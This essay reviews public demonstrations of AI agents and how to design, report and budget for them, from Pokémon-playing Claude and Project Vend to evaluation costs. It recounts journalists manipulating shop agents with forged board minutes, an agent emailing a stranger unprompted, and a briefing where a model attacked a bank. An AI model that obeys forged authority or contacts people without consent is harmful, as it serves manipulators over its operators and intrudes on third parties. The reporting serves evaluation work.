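The stream started in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) reports that on its second run the model took 78 hours to leave Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game. An average person finishes the whole game in about 26 hours. Claude had a lot of help, including a store of notes, tools for playing the game and a second copy of Claude that criticised the notes. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* reports that Claude won three badges.

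Later models got further but got stuck in new places. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) recounts that Opus 4.5 spent weeks searching an office building because it ignored the key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps, then spent months there failing to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.7 won in May 2026, a year after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the sister game, Pokémon Blue, with a stronger scaffold.

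Opus 4.7 was clearly better than the earlier models, but how much better is uncertain because its scaffold was also different. The developer added a zoom tool and a way to store screenshots, and let the model press more buttons in one step. He also removed some earlier aids, such as the critic. Nobody appears to have tried the older models in the new scaffold, so the step counts are not comparable. Still, Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, so better vision probably explains the improvement.

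A progress chart would show only that Opus 4.6 stopped at Victory Road. Viewers of the stream could ask why, and they disagreed. The main explanation is that the model had trouble seeing the screen. One regular viewer replied that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking tile and then dismissed it as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning. The distinction is useful to developers because a zoom tool can help with poor vision but not with poor reasoning.

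Viewers also saw the same mistake in many places. *On getting unstuck* (2026), whose author asked Opus 4.7 to look back over the runs, describes how Claude would write down a wild guess and later treat it as fact. qingze had already seen this problem in a small model, which wrote that it could not move in any direction and then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. qingze's instructions now tell the model to treat its notes as guesses, a fix that qingze could not have worked out from a final score.

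### The AI Village

The AI Village, which the group AI Digest has run since April 2025, comes closer to a demonstration of breadth. Several agents have their own computers and a shared chat, and the organisers give them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, holding an event in person or finding subscribers for a newsletter. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents of 2025 often invented facts, misjudged how certain they should be and repeated steps without making progress, but that models from late in the year did noticeably better. The project was still running when they surveyed it in April 2026. It shows what agents do with varied work, but it does not show how often they succeed because it has no fixed standard of success across its goals.

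The village's best-known failure is the hundreds of unsolicited emails that its agents tried to send. On Christmas Day 2025, when their goal was to perform random acts of kindness, one agent emailed a thank-you note to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Pike was furious, and Simon Willison then used the village's public records to work out how the agent had found his email address.

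The email might have counted as a success in a simple score of that day's work, since the agent chose a deserving person, found his address and wrote politely. But Pike had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and this problem became clear only when he reacted angrily. Demonstrators should have a person approve any message to a stranger before an agent sends it.

### Project Vend and its successors

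In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people filled the shelves. In its June 2025 report on the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would bear the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which a written test of shopkeeping would be unlikely to check for.

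For the second phase, the team used newer models and better tools and added another agent as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss were "largely eliminated". Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a profit every week, a slightly stronger claim, which shows how a careful result can become overstated when other people retell it.

Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a lot. The chief executive agent did not help much, because it approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of it. Anthropic also points out that both agents used the same model and so shared many blind spots. Customers had also grown tired of haggling, which may explain part of the improvement.

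Anthropic then offered the shop to a tougher audience, the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. According to an account by the Journal's Joanna Stern, carried in To Vima, she gave nearly 70 journalists access to it over three weeks in late 2025. They persuaded the older version to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The newer version, which had a second agent as chief executive, resisted for a while. Then a reporter presented forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended all profit-making, and both agents accepted them and made everything free again.

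Much the same system usually made money when its customers were colleagues and gave away its goods when they were trying to trick it. Either result alone is misleading, so demonstrators should always say who the customers were and whether they were trying to break the system. Anthropic also told Stern that the experiment used a model with fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, which makes the result a weaker guide to how the public version would behave.

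Andon Labs has since moved to full-sized businesses, which it describes as having no human decision-makers. According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent at its café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna, the agent running a shop called Andon Market, started in April 2026 with $100,000 and a three-year lease, and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

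Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty of other customers in September, with $60,000 left and sales far below the cost of running the model. The reporter could see this because screens in the shop display all its sales to the dollar. Few demonstrators would show their losses so openly, and doing so makes the project much easier to trust.

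It is harder to tell how much of the shop Luna runs. One clerk said that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. In August many headlines announced that Luna had fired a worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and had to be reminded of it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed it and carried it out. Listing the human interventions next to the announcement would have made the headlines more accurate, though duller.

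### Two presentations that misled

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws a duck, moves objects around and makes hand gestures while the model seems to watch and talk about what it sees. Bloomberg soon reported that Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed instructions, and that the conversation had not taken place live.

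In the film, the model appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the moving hand alone. In the version on Google's blog for developers, it received three still pictures together, along with a typed hint that they showed a game. A note under the video disclosed that Google had removed delays and shortened the answers, but not that it had changed what the model received. A caption on the screen, "The model saw three photographs and a typed hint", would have prevented the misunderstanding. Google had already published the real instructions on its blog, so the caption would have revealed nothing new, though it would have made the film less impressive.

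In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, objected that it badly misrepresented the work. Bloom had marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

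The announcement did not say where each solution came from. A list that marked each problem "new proof" or "found in an existing paper", with a reference to the paper, would have made the mistake almost impossible. Emailing Bloom before the announcement would also have caught it. Finding forgotten papers is valuable to mathematicians, and OpenAI could have presented these finds as an impressive demonstration of search, but they were not evidence that GPT-5 could solve an unsolved problem.

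### Demonstrations for lawmakers

Lawmakers may have to regulate systems that they are not allowed to try. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reports that US Senate offices have chatbots but are not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate. For many lawmakers, a briefing may be the closest they come to using these tools themselves.

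Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relays Punchbowl News's 26 June account of one such briefing. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said that Anthropic had told its Claude Mythos model to break into a bank and empty accounts, that the model did so, and that it could then find and repair the weakness. He also described a model that quickly produced a plan for a violent crime against a lawmaker. The briefing scared him, and he estimated that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was happening.

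He may well be right to worry, but the public account leaves out nearly everything a sceptic would ask about. The bank was presumably a simulation, but the article doesn't make this clear, and it doesn't give the number of attempts or the help the model received. Raw Story attributes the criminal plan to Anthropic's demonstration, while the Punchbowl passage it quotes refers only to "one unspecified model". Speed is also weak evidence of danger. To judge the plan, an expert would need to compare it with what a person could put together using a search engine.

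There are good reasons to hold some demonstrations in private. A public demonstration could teach criminals a method or reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Lawmakers can also ask basic questions more freely without cameras, and companies can show them systems that are months from release.

The objection to a private demonstration is that no one outside the room can check what happened. The company chooses what to show, and it has a large stake in what its guests decide afterwards. If it shows the one success out of fifty attempts, its guests can't tell that the other forty-nine failed. Experts who might have noticed something odd never see the demonstration, and a frightened lawmaker then describes it to others from memory.

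This is a serious objection, but better records can address much of it while keeping the demonstration closed. An evaluator with no stake in the company, perhaps from a government institute, could attend, read the full logs and publish a short statement. The statement would name the system and report the number of attempts, the help the system received and which parts were simulated, without describing any dangerous method. On the same day, the company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short string of characters computed from the files. Changing even one letter in the files would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so the company could not substitute a tidier version unnoticed, although the fingerprint would not prove that the logs were complete.

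The lawmakers invited to the briefing should also do some of the testing. Their staff could bring twenty harmless tasks from their own work, such as comparing two versions of a bill or finding an error in a budget table, and pick five at random at the briefing. Lawmakers would then see some ordinary successes and failures as well as the company's most alarming result.

### The one-page summary

Most people will learn about a demonstration from a clip or a headline, so it needs a summary short enough for a journalist to read before a deadline. The six things in the table fit on one page. The example is invented and uses the frame of 20 kinds of office work.

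| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | This model and scaffold can do at least 60% of office tasks on a computer, and at least one task of each of 20 kinds |
| The task frame | A published list of 20 kinds of work, with five tasks of each drawn by public lottery and one run per task |
| All the results | 71 of 100 tasks succeeded, give or take 8 points. All five floor-plan tasks failed, so the system missed the second part of the claim |
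| The help given | Staff typed 23 login codes and restarted crashed software twice. They gave no advice |
| The cost | $1,900 to run the system, and 210 hours of work by staff and graders |
| What was not tested | Physical work, telephone calls, jobs longer than a day, languages other than English, and whether the system succeeds every time |

The claim should be the sentence the team wrote before the first run, word for word. If the team rewrites it afterwards, they will probably leave out the floor plans. A table of results for all 20 kinds of task can go on the back of the page, with links to the tasks, logs and grades.

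If the demonstration includes a video, the most important facts should appear on screen, because people repost clips without the text underneath. A caption such as "Shown at 40 times normal speed; third attempt of three" fits in a corner of the picture. The team should pick the failure it shows at random, rather than choosing the most flattering or the funniest one.

The last row is the hardest to write because the team has to think of things it did not do. The team can ask somebody who has only seen the video to name five other jobs the system could probably handle. Any of those jobs that the team did not test belong in the last row.

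## Setting the budget, with four worked designs

A demonstration's budget must cover writing the tasks, running the model, renting equipment, grading, any human baseline, staff time and publication. If the tasks are short, most of the money can go on writing them, but if they are week-long projects, most of it goes on running and grading them. The budget also affects the result, because a system usually solves more tasks when more can be spent on each one.

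### What each part costs

Short runs are cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a public leaderboard for which nine models were run on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks HAL's costs down by benchmark. The median cost per task ranged from $0.18 for programming-contest problems to $3.26 for repairing real software, and the most expensive configuration cost $32 per task.

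These figures may be too high. Liu found that HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the total in 70 of 134 runs. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning in October 2026, but a month later they had not recalculated the costs. A team can catch this kind of mistake by comparing its log with the provider's bill.

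The scaffold can affect the cost of a demonstration more than the price of the model does. On HAL's test of website use, one scaffold running GPT-5 cost $171, while another running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored two points lower. It is therefore worth paying to try two scaffolds on a few spare tasks.

Longer work costs more, though often less than people might expect. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents that tested whether the conclusions of ten published papers held up under other reasonable analyses. The median cost was $56 a paper, for about three hours of agent time. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports about $65 a paper for agents that revised research papers in response to AI reviews. The researchers stopped at 30 papers because 100 would have cost $6,500. At the top of the range, Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use for each of their research papers.

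Equipment, grading and human baselines can each rival the model bill. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives an example of each:

- In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and has a graphics processor for 24 hours in each. One pass costs about $5,500, and about half of that is rent for the processors.
- PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers. The runs cost about $8,000 and a cheap AI judge adds $1,320, but a more expensive judge would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the runs.
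- For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is up to $56,800 of their time. One pass by an agent needs at most about $840 of rented processors.

The cost of a task depends on how hard it is to write and grade. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers $41 on average for samples of finished work, but Epoch AI warns that long or hard-to-grade tasks take more time and money to create. Tasks that involve pictures can still be cheap. At a staff outing, Epoch's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked AI systems which step in the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, and the team's informal trials suggested people could complete the task in well under half an hour.

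Staff time is easy to underestimate. Before HAL had shared software, one person could spend a week setting up a single benchmark. Reading the logs of the shadow evaluations took more than a hundred hours. Teams should also keep some money in reserve. HAL's organisers had to discard the results of customer-service runs they had paid for after discovering that the agent's instructions contained questions from the test. Publication costs much less, mainly for the staff time needed to remove private details from the logs, and it can save the next team from paying for the same runs.

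Some published ways to save money don't suit a demonstration. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranks agents well. The 83% saving projected by Hardy and colleagues also applies to rankings. A demonstration usually reports one system's success rate, and removing the easy and hard tasks would change what that rate means. The easy tasks also test abilities that viewers take for granted.

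### How the spending limit changes the score

Every run has a limit on time, money or tokens, and a system that reaches the limit fails the task even if it was close to finishing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator with a lower limit would have recorded the models as unable to do those tasks.

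A small token budget limits agents most on the longest tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute job takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

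The limit can therefore change the main result. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Someone who saw only the 2-hour figure might conclude that AI could not do a full day's work.

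Spending more on tokens raises scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam. They rose by only 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual token limit was already high, and HealthBench, a medical test whose usual limit was low. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

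Part of these gains came from extra guesses. The models could submit many answers, and on most of the tests a task counted as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. As with repeated tries, a demonstrator who allows multiple submissions should also publish the score for the first answer.

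Higher spending also brings diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points on its cybersecurity tasks. Suppose a system succeeds on 50% of tasks at $2 each and gains five points with each doubling. Reaching 70% would then take four doublings, or $32 a task. Either score would be accurate for this system, so the spending limit belongs in the same sentence as the score, as in "70%, at up to $32 a task".

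A low limit can be reasonable if the team states it. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token limit for some comparisons because, without it, models succeeded so often that their time horizons became impossible to calculate. A demonstrator might choose a limit of $2 per task because that is what customers would pay.

The simplest check is to run the same tasks again with a larger limit. Sixty short tasks at $8 each cost $480. If the score barely moves, the original limit probably didn't matter, and if it jumps, the team should publish both scores. The record of how much each run used can also suggest whether the limit mattered. In the no-feedback half of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues found that about a third of runs on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, used all their tokens, while no runs on HealthBench did.

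### Four designs at invented prices

The table compares four ways to spend a budget. The prices are invented, though the running costs are close to the real ones above. Writing a task costs $100 in every design. Running a task costs $2 if it is short, $50 if it would take a person half a day, and $3,000 if it is a long project. A professional charges $100 to grade a half-day task, and an expert charges $2,400 to grade a long project (three days at $100 an hour). As before, the errors are calculated for a true success rate of 70% and task families whose rates vary by 25 points.

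| | A: short tasks | B: half-day tasks | C: long projects | D: A plus three projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12 families of 5 | 20 families of 3 | 8, all from different families | 60 short, 3 long |
| Writing | $6,000 | $6,000 | $800 | $6,300 |
| Running | $120 | $3,000 | $24,000 | $9,120 |
| Grading | Automatic | $6,000 | $19,200 | $7,200 |
| Total | $6,120 | $15,000 | $44,000 | $22,620 |
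| Standard error of the success rate | 9 points | 7 points | 16 points | 9 points, for the short tasks only |

The totals leave out staff time, equipment, human baselines and publication. These expenses could easily double the cost of A, since a hundred hours of staff time at $60 an hour is $6,000. The totals also leave out the cost of setting up each new family. Five tasks per family is best for A if that cost is about $1,000, and fewer would be better if it were lower.

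Design A supports a claim about typical performance on short tasks that a computer can check, such as "70%, give or take 19 points, at up to $2 a task". It should convince technical readers, because anyone with the tasks can repeat the demonstration for $120. A critic would object that developers train their models on this kind of task and that most jobs involve work no program can check.

To answer that objection, another $10,000 should go on 40 half-day tasks from 20 new families, with professionals grading the results. Those tasks would give a separate success rate with an error of about 8 points. Spending the money on more short tasks would add 19 families and cut the current error from 9 points to 5, but it would not answer the objection. A demonstration with only checkable tasks could overstate the success rate by 20 points, as in the earlier example, and a smaller error would just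 make the wrong number look more precise. Rerunning the original tasks would be the worst use of the money, since even 5,000 more runs would leave A's error at about 8 points.

Design B measures how often the system does half a day's work to a professional standard, which is what most employers care about. The result would be 70%, give or take 16 points. People who do these jobs should also find it more convincing than A, because others in their profession judged the work. A critic would ask how often a person would meet the same standard, and whether another grader would agree.

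The next $10,000 should therefore pay for human attempts. Each attempt would cost $200 for half a day's work and $100 for grading, so the money would buy 33, enough for at least one in every family. Spending the money on 13 more families would cut the error only from 7 points to 6, and viewers would still not know whether 70% was good.

Design C costs the most and gives the least precise success rate, at 70%, give or take 38 points. Even if the system completed all eight projects, its true failure rate could be as high as 31%. The design supports up to eight ceiling claims, one for each project that succeeds. Those claims could convince people who doubt that AI can do such work at all, and could give officials an early warning. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* argues for paying for such tests. Thorough evaluation of the newest models may cost millions of dollars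 a year, but the abilities it reveals will probably soon become much cheaper to use.

A critic of design C would ask who chose the projects, how much help the system had, and whether another expert would have given the same grade. A ninth project would cost $5,500 and reduce the error only from 16 points to 15. Adding all of design A for $6,120 would be much better, because C would then include a usable success rate for at least some kinds of work. The remaining $3,880 would pay for a second expert to grade the most disputed project.

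Design D supports Design A's claim about short tasks and up to three ceiling claims about long projects. It suits a mixed audience, such as lawmakers or the general press, who want to see something impressive but should also hear how often the system fails at ordinary work. Its main weakness is that viewers may assume the 70% also applies to the long projects. The team should never combine the 63 results into one score and should show the short-task failures in the same video as the projects.

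D also has nothing between tasks that take minutes and projects that take days. The next $10,000 should go to filling that gap with the same 40 half-day tasks that would improve A.

### When the mixed design is worth its price

The three long projects in D cost $16,500. If the team spent that on more short tasks instead, it would have 44 families, and the margin of error on the success rate would shrink from 19 points to 9. D is the better purchase only if the audience has a question that a more precise success rate wouldn't answer. For example, lawmakers may want to know whether an agent can work for days without losing track of its instructions. Sixty short tasks would give them almost no evidence about that.

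D is also a better general-purpose choice than C. It costs about half as much and also gives a success rate, though it includes five fewer projects. C is better if each project is likely to fail and the sole aim is to find out whether a system can ever complete one. If the system has a 20% chance of completing a project, D's three projects will all fail 51% of the time, while C's eight will all fail 17% of the time. With a 50% chance of success, the figures are 12.5% and 0.4%.

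Three failures can still be worth publishing, as two were in the shadow evaluations. A team that would publish the projects only if they succeeded should not choose design D.

For an employer deciding whether to hand over half-day jobs, B is better than D and costs $7,620 less. Someone who wants both short and half-day tasks can buy the improved version of A for $16,120, which gives two success rates and is still cheaper than D.

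Teams that want long projects should first look for cheaper ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier open-world evaluations cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear link between price and difficulty. Their App Store run cost about $1,000, a third of the price assumed here, and Apple did some of the grading for free. If another group has already published a similar project with full logs, for the same model and scaffold, the team can cite that run and spend the money on half-day tasks instead.
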